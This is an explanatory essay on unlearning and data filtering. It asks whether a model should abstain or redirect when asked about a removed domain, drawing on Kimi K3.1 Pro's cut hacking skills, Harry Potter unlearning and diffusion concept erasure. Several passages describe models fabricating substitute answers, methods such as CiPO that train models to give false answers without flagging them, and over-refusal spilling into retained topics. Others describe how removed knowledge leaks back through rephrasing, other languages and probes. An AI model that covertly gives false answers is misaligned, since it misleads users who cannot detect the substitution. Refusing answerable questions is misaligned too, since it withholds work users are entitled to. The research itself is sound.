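# Should an AI model abstain or redirect when asked about a domain removed from it?

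## What it means to remove a domain, and how a model can respond afterwards

A removed domain is a subject, class or skill that developers have tried to take out of an AI model, or to keep out from the start. They may want a chatbot that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, or a privacy law may require them to erase what the model has learned about a particular person. People still ask about the domain after its removal, and because a language model works by generating one likely word after another, it will produce some reply to each request.

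Suppose that a user asks a model without medical knowledge whether dry lips are a sign of illness. The model might reply in any of these ways:

- "I don't know."
- "I won't answer medical questions."
- "Dry lips can indeed be a symptom of various conditions, including cancer..."
- "Lots of things affect how we feel. Drink some water, get some rest and talk to someone you trust."

The third reply is real. It came from one of the language models that Rathi and Radford (2026) trained on text with the medical content removed, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Other answers got stuck in loops, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria".

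The first two replies are abstentions, in which the model says openly that it cannot or will not answer. The other two are redirects, in which the model substitutes some other behaviour for the answer. The substitute can be generic or false, as it is here, but it can also address a neighbouring topic or be a weakened version of what the model could have said.

### How developers remove a domain

The most direct way to remove a domain is to keep the model from learning it in the first place. In data filtering, developers run a classifier over the training text and leave out whatever belongs to the domain. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), were too small to show dangerous skills. They tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

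Filtering out whole documents removes too much for that purpose. An article on hydroponic farming may mention salmonella in a single clause, and dropping the article also removes its information about farming. So Rathi and Radford also filtered by token, the word or word fragment that a language model reads and predicts. One variant, loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens as context but doesn't train it to predict them. The other also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word. Placeholders leave gaps in the text, but with loss masking alone the model may learn something about the medical words from reading them. Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions.

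Unlearning starts from a finished model instead, because training a large one again from scratch costs too much for most people. Developers collect a forget set, the examples whose influence they want gone, and a retain set, the examples whose influence should stay, and train the model further on both. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write the usual objective like this:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

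Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a prompt and y for its answer. D_F is the forget set and D_R the retain set. The forget loss, L_f, is low when the model has forgotten D_F, as the method defines forgetting. The retain loss, L_r, is low when the model still predicts D_R well, or still predicts it just as the original model did. λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. The methods differ mainly in their choice of L_f.

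Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training. Training normally raises log p(y|x), the log-probability of the right answer, whereas GA uses this quantity as its loss and lowers it. The loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability approaches minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the answer has become extremely unlikely, which tends to damage the model's other abilities.

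Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a floor in. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe it as a form of gradient ascent with adaptive weights, and a little algebra shows why. Write r for the answer's present probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss then comes to

$$\mathcal{L}_f=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

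where β is a setting that the developer chooses. The strength with which this loss pulls log p(y|x) down is 2r^β/(1+r^β). At the start r is 1 and the pull is 1, the same as in GA. With β at 1, by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely the pull has dropped to about 0.02, and the method more or less leaves that example alone.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its next word. RMU trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations pointing in a random direction, while activations for the retain set stay close to where they were. When the model is then asked about a removed topic such as viruses, its later layers receive something close to noise.

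Refusal training uses the same method with a scripted reply. In Yuan and colleagues' version, developers train the model to answer each question in the forget set with a random choice from 100 templates similar to "I don't know". This may not remove any knowledge. Gu and colleagues use the term "masked knowledge" for cases where a model refuses in conversation but still picks the right option in a multiple-choice test. Rathi and Radford argue more broadly that safeguards added after the main training leave the capability in the underlying model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the safeguards) or some further training can bring it out again.

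Developers can also combine these approaches. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training text and, once every 50 training steps, took a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They found that an adversary would need about 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring their largest model, with about a billion parameters, up to an unfiltered model's level at predicting medical papers.

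### What takes the place of the lost answer

Glarou and Jaggi point out that filtering gives a model no explicit signal about how to behave on the removed domain. Its behaviour there depends on what it learned from the remaining text. The unlearning objective doesn't specify this behaviour either. With GA or NPO, the forget loss contains only the old answer, y, and falls as y becomes less likely. The probabilities of all possible replies must add up to one, so if the probability of y drops from 90% to 1%, the other 89 percentage points must go to other replies. The forget loss doesn't determine which replies those are, and neither does the retain loss, since it covers only prompts from the retain set.

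After a domain is removed, a model often answers questions about it with a plausible error. Yuan and colleagues ran their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. One question asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, who is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered that her name was Fatima Al-Sabah. Gu and colleagues give a more serious example with Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of its cardiovascular risks. A model treated with RMU made up a description of the drug, while one treated with NPO repeated abnormal tokens, which at least lets the user see that something is broken.

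Under the traditional standard for unlearning, the unlearned model should behave just like a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. For a small classifier, researchers can train that second model and compare the two. Yuan and colleagues doubt that the standard means much for large language models, because few people can pay for the retraining and it is hard to find every passage that bears on the target in a corpus scraped from the internet. They add that even with the money and the data, no one could predict how the retrained model would respond. As a stand-in, they tested a base model fine-tuned only on the retained TOFU authors. It hallucinated on 74% of the questions about the authors left out of its training, as judged by GPT-4o.

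Unlearning methods differ in whether the developer specifies a reply. In untargeted unlearning, the model only has to stop giving out the forgotten content. GA, NPO and RMU are untargeted because none of them specifies a reply. In targeted unlearning, the developer chooses the reply in advance, usually an "I don't know" template.

Both approaches have problems, and Yuan and colleagues propose a fix for each. Untargeted unlearning doesn't otherwise specify what the model should output, so they train it to spread its probability as evenly as possible over every next token, which keeps it from favoring any answer about the subject. With targeted unlearning, a model that learns to say "I don't know" about some authors starts to say it about others it knows well. This is over-refusal, which means abstaining on requests outside the removed domain that the model could properly answer. To counter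 this, they add a loss term that protects the original answers on the retain set.

### What a reply tells the user

A model needs a signal, or flag, that a request falls in the removed domain if it is to abstain only where it should. The flag can come from the model itself or from a separate classifier that monitors incoming requests. When the user is told about the flag, the message can mean quite different things, and everyday phrasing makes them hard to tell apart.

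"I do not know" is a claim about what the model contains now, and it is false if training has only suppressed knowledge that the model still has. "I was built not to know" is a claim about the model's history. It lets the user know that the subject was left out on purpose and that the answer may well be easy to find elsewhere. A model has no record of the text that its developers withheld, so someone has to inform it of the gap, through further training or through instructions that accompany each request. "I will not say" is a claim about policy. It can be true whether or not the model knows the subject, although most people who hear it will assume that the model does. A user who received any of the four replies about dry lips would not learn that developers had removed medicine from the model.

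Redirects also differ in what the user learns from them. An open redirect includes a notice that the reply is a substitute, such as "I can't help with medical questions, but here is how to find a pharmacist." A covert redirect gives the substitute without notice, so the user naturally takes it for the model's real answer. The bland advice about water and rest is a covert redirect if the model gives it alone.

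Some developers build covert redirects on purpose. Gu and colleagues discuss a family of unlearning methods that replace forgotten facts with plausible alternatives. A system can also divert requests as they come in, which still requires a flag, but the system doesn't show it to the user. The answer about cancer was also covert, but nobody planned it. The person with dry lips can't tell a planned substitute from an accidental one.

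### Partial removal in a released model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried removal on a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published a measurement of the effect. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it, and the company cannot recall the copies. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward the model for success, but kept general coding skills, as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

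Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's in-house test. Each task concerns a recently disclosed vulnerability in software such as the Linux kernel or Node.js. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and it succeeds if it runs code of its choosing on the target within three attempts. A version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

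So the removal was partial. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement that the uncut version had made over K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, so part of the reason may be that the model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. General coding skill probably also carries over to writing exploits. Baptista quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a goal that depends on how the model compares with others and doesn't require it to know nothing about hacking.

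It would be false for a model like this one to say "I do not know how to write exploits." It could truthfully say "My developers left out hacking material," but a user who heard only that might expect a score well below 81%. The score also does not show how the model behaves when it fails, because openly admitting failure and confidently presenting an exploit that does not work both count as zero.

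### Three positions

One view is that a model should abstain, so that the user knows it can't answer and can look elsewhere. A second is that it should redirect, giving the user something safe or useful instead. A third is that it should reply as a model retrained without the domain would, including any mistakes that model would make.

Much of the disagreement is about questions that experiments can help answer. A system must recognise a request before it can deliberately abstain or redirect, and a model may not be able to recognise a subject it never learned. The value of an "I don't know" depends on whether the knowledge is really gone. It is also unclear whether someone trying to misuse the model might gain more from an open refusal, which reveals what is restricted, or from a weakened answer, which may still contain useful information. Training a model to refuse in one domain may make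 it too quick to refuse in others, and training it to give false answers there may make it less truthful elsewhere. Experiments cannot settle whether users are entitled to know when they receive a substitute answer, or whether the danger of the subject changes that.

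## The case for abstaining

The case for abstaining rests on the harm wrong answers do and on what honesty requires. The argument from harm is much older than language models and can be expressed as a formula.

### The price of a wrong answer

C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters. When worn type or smudges made a character hard to identify, the machine could guess or reject it. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow assigned a loss to the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting a character and showed how the rates of error and rejection depend on each other.

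A simple version of the rule gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away c points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-c)=p-c(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c at 4, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. A model whose accuracy on four-option questions about a removed domain has fallen to 25% is at the rate expected from blind guessing, which Gu and colleagues treat as the ideal result on their test of hazardous biology. Its expected score per answer is 0.25 − 4 × 0.75, or −2.75. Over 100 questions it would score −275 on average, while saying "I don't know" every time would score 0.

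The conclusion doesn't depend on a penalty as high as 4. At 25% accuracy, answering loses points on average whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a third of the reward for a right one. Guesses are even less likely to be right on open questions, which have no options to pick from. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

Abstaining can also do harm, for example when someone needs advice at once. If abstaining loses d points, the threshold drops to (c − d)/(1 + c). With c at 4 and d at 1, the model should answer when it has a better than 60% chance of being right. If its chance is only 25%, d would have to exceed 2.75 for guessing to be worthwhile.

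The scoring, however, counts every right answer as a benefit. That is reasonable for the person with dry lips, but not for someone who wants to build a weapon. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the hacking tasks in Moonshot's test, so with c at 4, Chow's rule would narrowly favour letting it try. A developer who wants such a model to decline would have to argue instead that a right answer would do harm.

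### Coverage and selective risk

Real systems receive a mixture of questions, and abstaining on some of them changes both how often the system answers and how often its answers are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a number for each. They split a system into a classifier f, which picks an answer, and a selection function g, which gives the probability that the system will release the answer instead of abstaining. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers:

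$$\Phi(f,g)=\mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

Selective risk is the average loss on those inputs:

$$R(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}$$

Here X is the input, Y the true answer and ℓ the loss from answering f(X). If every error has a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions. It correctly answers 90% of the 900 ordinary questions and 25% of the 100 from a removed domain.

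| Policy | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Score, c = 4 | Score, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 835 | 165 | 100% | 16.5% | 175 | 670 |
| Abstain on the removed domain | 810 | 90 | 90% | 10% | 450 | 720 |
| Abstain on the removed domain and a random tenth of the rest | 729 | 81 | 81% | 10% | 405 | 648 |

The last row shows over-refusal, which someone looking only at the error rate would miss because it leaves selective risk unchanged. The model can over-refuse much more when wrong answers carry a large penalty. With c at 4, abstaining is better than answering everything until the model refuses about 60% of the ordinary questions. With c at 1, refusing 7% of them is enough to cancel the benefit. So the argument from error penalties is strongest in subjects such as medicine, where errors are serious, and much weaker for trivia.

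Developers may not be able to put a number on c, but they can still use a threshold, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) showed in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The paper compared three goals: minimising expected loss with a fixed penalty for abstaining, maximising coverage under a cap on selective risk, and minimising selective risk with a floor on coverage. All three lead to the same kind of policy, in which the system answers when the expected loss on an input is below a threshold and abstains when it is above.

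El-Yaniv and Wiener also analysed an extreme case that resembles a removed domain. They assumed that the training labels contain no errors and that the true rule is in a known set of candidates. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits the training data and answers only where all of them agree. Its answers are never wrong, because the true rule is one of the candidates that agree.

After data filtering, many candidate rules may fit the remaining data equally well but disagree about the missing subject, and the strategy abstains where they disagree. This can be far too cautious. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener found a case in which any system that guarantees zero errors has to abstain on every input. It would also be impossible to list all the rules that a large language model might have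 learned. The result gives a reason to abstain where the data leave the answer open, but no practical way to do it.

### Why models guess anyway

Language models often guess where Chow's rule would have them abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this to the tests developers use to compare models. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. If a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention, c and the threshold are both 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making, as it is for students who fill in every blank on an exam.

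If a test counts only correct answers, a model that guesses on 100 four-option questions about a removed domain will score about 25, and a model that abstains will score 0. A developer choosing on accuracy would keep the model that guesses.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would lower the model's score on a leaderboard based on accuracy. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

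Those figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%. If a wrong answer scored −4, the average score would rise from −0.41 to 0.25.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in the question itself. In the 2025 version, the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is Chow's formula solved for the penalty. The penalty is 4 points for a threshold of 0.8 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9.

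Better tests would not remove all of the pressure to guess, because some of it comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues studied arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from patterns. They proved that a pretrained model with realistic probabilities will state falsehoods about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Facts that developers have successfully filtered out don't appear in the training data at all.

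Guessing is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that stores answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But a developer has to add abstention, because predicting text doesn't produce it.

OpenAI, where several of these researchers work, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a model with 25% accuracy scores better by abstaining only when a wrong answer loses more than a third of a point. A deliberately weakened answer also has no obvious place in the ranking, because it can be correct and still leave out something the user needed.

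### Honest unlearning and honest ignorance

A wrong answer does the most damage when it looks right. Someone who believed the unlearned model's invented description of Vioxx might never find out why the painkiller was withdrawn from the market. "I don't know" would at least have given that person a reason to look elsewhere.

Gu and colleagues turn this concern into a definition of honest unlearning. They start from two abilities that earlier researchers associated with honesty in language models, self-knowledge (telling what the model knows from what it doesn't) and self-expression (conveying this reliably). An honestly unlearned model stays useful and honest on the retain set, has actually lost the knowledge in the forget set, and consistently acknowledges that it lacks this knowledge.

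They count a reply about forgotten material as dishonest if the model does any of the following:

- It confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge.
- It fabricates an explanation or a substitute, as with Vioxx.
- It declines or expresses uncertainty at first, but stops doing so when the user rephrases the question or presses a little.

Gu and colleagues test for the last of these by following each refusal with the question "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They had in mind ordinary users, who might well ask twice, rather than determined attackers. They require consistency only for factual and high-risk questions, because people expect creative work such as poems to vary.

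"Dishonest" is a broad word for these behaviors. A model that correctly reconstructs a fact it was meant to forget has failed its developers, and perhaps the person whose data they promised to erase, but it has not misled the user. The definition also compares a model's output only with what the model still contains, so it doesn't require any intention to deceive.

The main argument for abstaining is that fabrication leaves the user with a false belief. Gu and colleagues hold developers who plan a substitute answer in advance to the same standard. They argue that a plausible invented fact misleads the user more than an open admission of uncertainty. They argue from the user's point of view but did not run a user study.

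Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, define forgetting more exactly. Their goal for models that handle both images and text is what they call "honest ignorance", which has three criteria.

The first applies to multiple-choice questions where the model isn't allowed to refuse. The model should not consistently rank the right answer either first or last. If it consistently ranked the right answer last, which Chen and colleagues call "anti-knowledge", anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the answer by picking the lowest-ranked option. Methods that keep pushing down the probability of the old answer, such as gradient ascent, run this risk.

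The second criterion is selective refusal. The model should abstain on close to 100% of questions in the forget set and close to 0% in the retain set. The third is that performance on retained material and general knowledge should stay about the same.

A model that meets the first criterion can truthfully say "I don't know". The second requires it to say so, and only about the removed material. None of the three criteria covers what happens when the user asks again, so it makes sense to add the follow-up question that Gu and colleagues use.

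### When the model's confidence is wrong

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a model can only estimate it. The estimate is useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Removing a domain can destroy calibration. Gu and colleagues found that after gradient ascent or NPO, models answering multiple-choice questions put almost all of the first-token probability on a few tokens, often irrelevant ones. If a model is 99% confident on every question but right only 25% of the time, Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 will never make it abstain.

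Models with nothing removed also have this problem. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In the 2026 experiments, they gave four leading models of late 2025 a marking scheme equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points for each error. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but all four still scored below zero under both schemes, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

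This is a serious objection to letting a model decide when to abstain. It matters less if the developers decide, because they know which domain they removed and can measure the model's accuracy there. If the accuracy is 25%, they can have the model abstain throughout the domain, however confident it appears. Statisticians adjust Chow's rule in a similar way, by using separate thresholds for different classes, which can work better than a single threshold when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

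Blanket abstention does waste whatever the model still knows. Suppose a model knows 20 of 100 open questions for certain and would get another 5 right by luck. With a penalty c of 4 points per wrong answer, a perfectly calibrated model would answer only the 20 and score 20, while blanket abstention would score 0 and answering everything would score −275. Blanket abstention therefore achieves most of the improvement over answering everything without calibration, though it does require a reliable flag for the domain.

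### When "I don't know" misleads

When a model that can discuss almost anything says "I don't know", the user may conclude that the answer is obscure or that nobody has found it. Someone who asks why a painkiller disappeared from pharmacies might give up, even though the answer is in any encyclopedia. The user has no way of guessing that the model gave this reply because a developer chose to remove the subject.

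Training can build in the same confusion. Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, starts with a model that has already been through RMU. They ask it 20 questions it cannot answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois, and record its internal activations just before it replies. They then train the model to produce similar activations for text from the forget set. Much of the biology in that set is in textbooks, but the model learns to respond as if questions about it had no available answer.

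Their measure of refusal searches each reply for expressions such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer" and counts any match as a refusal. A high refusal rate therefore shows that the model declined, but not that it gave the user a true reason. Chen and colleagues come a little closer to the truth with their training signal for refusals, which comes from a copy of the original model that they prompt to acknowledge that the information is unavailable.

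Someone who favours abstaining can accept this objection and have the model say that the gap is deliberate: "My developers left most medical material out of my training, so I can't answer this reliably. A pharmacist can." This answer is true even if the model retains some medical knowledge.

Developers may not want a model to abstain, because abstaining reveals which subjects are restricted. If they have erased one person's data, it may also reveal that the model once had that data.

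## The case for redirecting

Abstaining keeps a model from stating falsehoods, but it gives the user nothing useful and reveals what is restricted. A redirect can avoid both problems. The developer might map a request to a broader category (any cat in place of Grumpy Cat, the internet celebrity), a similar object (a moving van in place of a garbage truck), a falsehood (an invented birthplace), or a safe alternative that the model openly offers.

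Some systems always produce an output. An image generator turns every prompt into a picture, so a developer who stops it from drawing Grumpy Cat has to decide what it will draw instead. The product around the generator could show an error message, but people who download the generator itself can run it without that message.

Even when a model could abstain, a substitute may be more useful. A child who wants a story about a school for wizards will probably prefer a story about an invented school to an apology. A substitute can also avoid revealing what was removed. If developers have erased one person's data, a vague answer like those the model gives about other obscure people reveals much less than a refusal.

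Unlearning researchers also have a technical reason to favor redirecting. Training a model on a substitute answer specifies what it should say, which gradient ascent does not, and appears to avoid the over-refusal that refusal training can cause. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* that these advantages may be why the field has increasingly turned to this method.

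### Replacing Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot model from Meta. The removal took about one hour of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), compared with more than 184,000 hours for pretraining.

Eldan and Russinovich had reasons not to rely on gradient ascent. If a passage in the books reads "Hello. My name is Harry," punishing the model for predicting "Harry" would mostly damage its understanding of "my name is". And if training pushed down "Ron" as the answer to who Harry's best friends are, "Hermione" would take its place. They wanted instead to give the model an alternative for every token, the one that a model not trained on the books would have predicted. They called this the generic prediction and estimated it in two ways.

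One way uses a reinforced model, which is the original, or baseline, model after further training on the books and on synthetic text about them. It is so steeped in the novels that it continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when the prompt never mentions Harry Potter. If a token's score rises between the baseline and the reinforced model, the token probably has something to do with the books. The formula therefore lowers it:

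$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Each v is a list of scores, one for every token that could come next. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only increases count. The strength of the correction is α, which Eldan and Russinovich set to 5. If "Ron" scores 10 in the baseline model and 12 in the reinforced one, its generic score is 10 − 5 × 2, or 0. If "her" scores 7 in both models, it stays at 7 and becomes the new prediction.

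The formula fails when the baseline model is already almost certain of "Ron", because more training can hardly raise that score. It can also fail if the reinforced model prefers "Hermione" where the baseline preferred "Ron", because it then lowers the score for "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" with the highest score.

So Eldan and Russinovich also replaced the names. They had GPT-4 list expressions peculiar to the books from passages of the text and suggest a generic counterpart for each, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. Hogwarts became Mystic Academy, Quidditch became Skyball and Harry became Jon. They then recorded the baseline model's predictions on the translated text. After "Jon studies", for instance, the model is not especially likely to predict "magic".

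They then combined the two methods by replacing v_baseline in the formula with the scores from the translated text. The token with the highest result became the training label. They fine-tuned the baseline model to predict these labels after the *original* text, so that "Harry Potter studies" would lead to the sort of word that follows "Jon studies". About 150 training steps were enough.

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the model's link between Harry Potter and magic. Just renaming Harry inside the model would not have worked, since a user could ask about Jon and translate the answer back. But replacing names also taught the model inconsistent sentences such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon.'" To limit this, they trained only on a name's first appearance in each block of text and lowered the scores of counterparts to names that had already appeared.

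After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, dropped from 0.290 to 0.007. The model lost little elsewhere. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 57.7% to 55.7%.

Some of the new replies are good substitutes. Given the words "Ron and Hermione went", the model continued "to the park to play some basketball", which is a fine way to start a story. But the same training also led it to reply, when asked who Harry Potter is, that he is "a British actor, writer, and director". Redirecting works better for story prompts than for factual questions, because an invented answer to a factual question can be false.

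### How much the model forgot

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. For example, the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They released the model and invited others to look for more leaks.

In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) needed only ten prompts to draw out knowledge of Harry Potter from a model that was supposed to have forgotten it. Two replies named Harry Potter and two others came close. In one test, Shostack asked what a muggle is and told the model not to make anything up. The model correctly explained that a muggle is a person without magic in the Harry Potter books, but wrongly said Terry Pratchett wrote them.

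In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) put the drop in familiarity at 77%. They suspected that this measure favoured the method, because a high score requires terms that the model has learned to avoid. On trivia questions about the books, the unlearned model did about as well as the original, and slightly better when the answers were short. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, recovered the answers to easy questions as accurately as before. The model had also become less familiar with related subjects, such as English mythology and the making of the films.

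Switching languages could also recover the model's knowledge of the books. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily drew out facts about Harry Potter. Lynch and colleagues, however, found lower familiarity in Russian and Spanish than the original model showed, though the original also did poorly in those languages.

The 2023 survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* defends the method by arguing that resisting a motivated adversary may be too high a standard, and that performance on average prompts might be a better one. That seems fair for a redirect meant to serve ordinary users. But ordinary prompts include trivia questions and questions about what a muggle is, so this standard covers them too.

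Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, kept the idea of changing names but included "not fabricating facts" among their criteria for success. One of their examples is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. If developers replace his name with one other name, the model may learn to give that other person's birthplace as Wattenbach's. Liu and colleagues instead ran the text with several names, changed each name back in the output and averaged the predictions. With 20 names from 20 different towns, each town would get a probability of only about 5%, so the model would not learn to be confident about any one town. Liu and colleagues found the averaging essential for reducing hallucination.

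### What an image generator should draw instead

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) first tried the equivalent of gradient ascent, which made the pictures increasingly noisy and damaged related concepts. They asked "what should be generated instead" of something the model is meant to stop drawing.

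They had the developer choose an anchor concept, which should be similar to the unwanted one or include it. Grumpy Cat became a cat, R2D2 a robot and a Van Gogh an ordinary painting. Training then minimises a close approximation of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\big\|\Phi(x_t,c,t)-\hat\Phi(x_t,c^{*},t)\big\|\right]$$

Here x_t is a partly noisy image at step t, w_t is a weight for that step, c is a prompt with the anchor ("a cute little cat"), and c* is the same prompt with the unwanted concept ("a cute little Grumpy Cat"). Φ and Φ̂ are the noise predictions of the original and new networks. When the two match, the model treats a request for Grumpy Cat as a request for a cat.

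Redirecting took about five minutes per concept. A model that no longer imitated Van Gogh's style on request could still produce *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the painting's title, and its imitations of Monet got slightly worse. Kumari and colleagues also tried two other anchors for Grumpy Cat, the British Shorthair breed and the cat family as a whole, and reported that both worked well.

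Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that the effect of erasing a concept depends on what it is mapped to. They assembled 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. They erased one concept from each group in seven ways, mapping it to a synonym, one of two near neighbours, a broader category, one of two unrelated concepts, or an empty prompt. They then had the model draw 500 pictures of every concept and used an image classifier to see which concepts it could still draw.

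Erasing a concept mostly damaged concepts close to it, whichever target replaced it. Synonyms did the least damage but also erased the least, because a "waste collection vehicle" looks like a garbage truck. Unrelated targets did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Near neighbours preserved the other concepts best in all five groups. For example, turning an English springer into a Clumber spaniel worked better than turning it into a generic dog. Mapping to a broader category still harmed related concepts and tended to erase slightly less well.

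Bui and colleagues then built a method that searches for a suitable target during training, and tested it by erasing five of ten kinds of object. They counted an image of the other five kinds as recognisable if the right label was among a classifier's top five guesses. The original model's images were recognisable 97.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% after their method and between 49.5% and 79.9% after five earlier methods. Kumari and colleagues' method scored 66.5%. The new method erased a little less thoroughly than most of the others, and it differs from them in more than its target, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap.

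The gap can be much smaller in newer work. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares empty, random and deliberately chosen targets for five kinds of object, including airplanes and cats. Accuracy on the concepts to be kept averaged 97.9%, 98.3% and 98.7% respectively. In a test that erased 100 celebrities at once, mapping them all to "car" preserved others better than mapping them to an empty prompt (94.7% against 91.6%).

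Developers also haven't settled on how to handle concepts close to the removed one. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) redirects to the broader category when there is a clear one, and otherwise to a distinctly different member of the same category. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) maps celebrities to "person" and Mickey Mouse to "cartoon". *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) protects nearby concepts directly. It weakens the unwanted concept in the model's representation of the prompt, then adds back a controlled amount of the neighbouring concepts.

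These measurements cover only what the rest of the model can still do, so they don't show whether a person who wanted a garbage truck would be happy with a moving van.

### Substituting a falsehood

Redirecting a language model to a related concept can easily make it say something false. If it is asked where Stephen King was born and gives another writer's birthplace, the answer is wrong, whereas an image model that draws a moving van in place of a removed concept has still produced a good picture of something.

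Some developers deliberately choose covert redirection, in which the model gives false answers without saying they are false. *CiPO* (2026) presents an unlearning method for models that reason before they answer. The method instructs a language model to write replacement answers that are "plausible but counterfactual", to change all the facts and not to mention that the answers are counterfactual.

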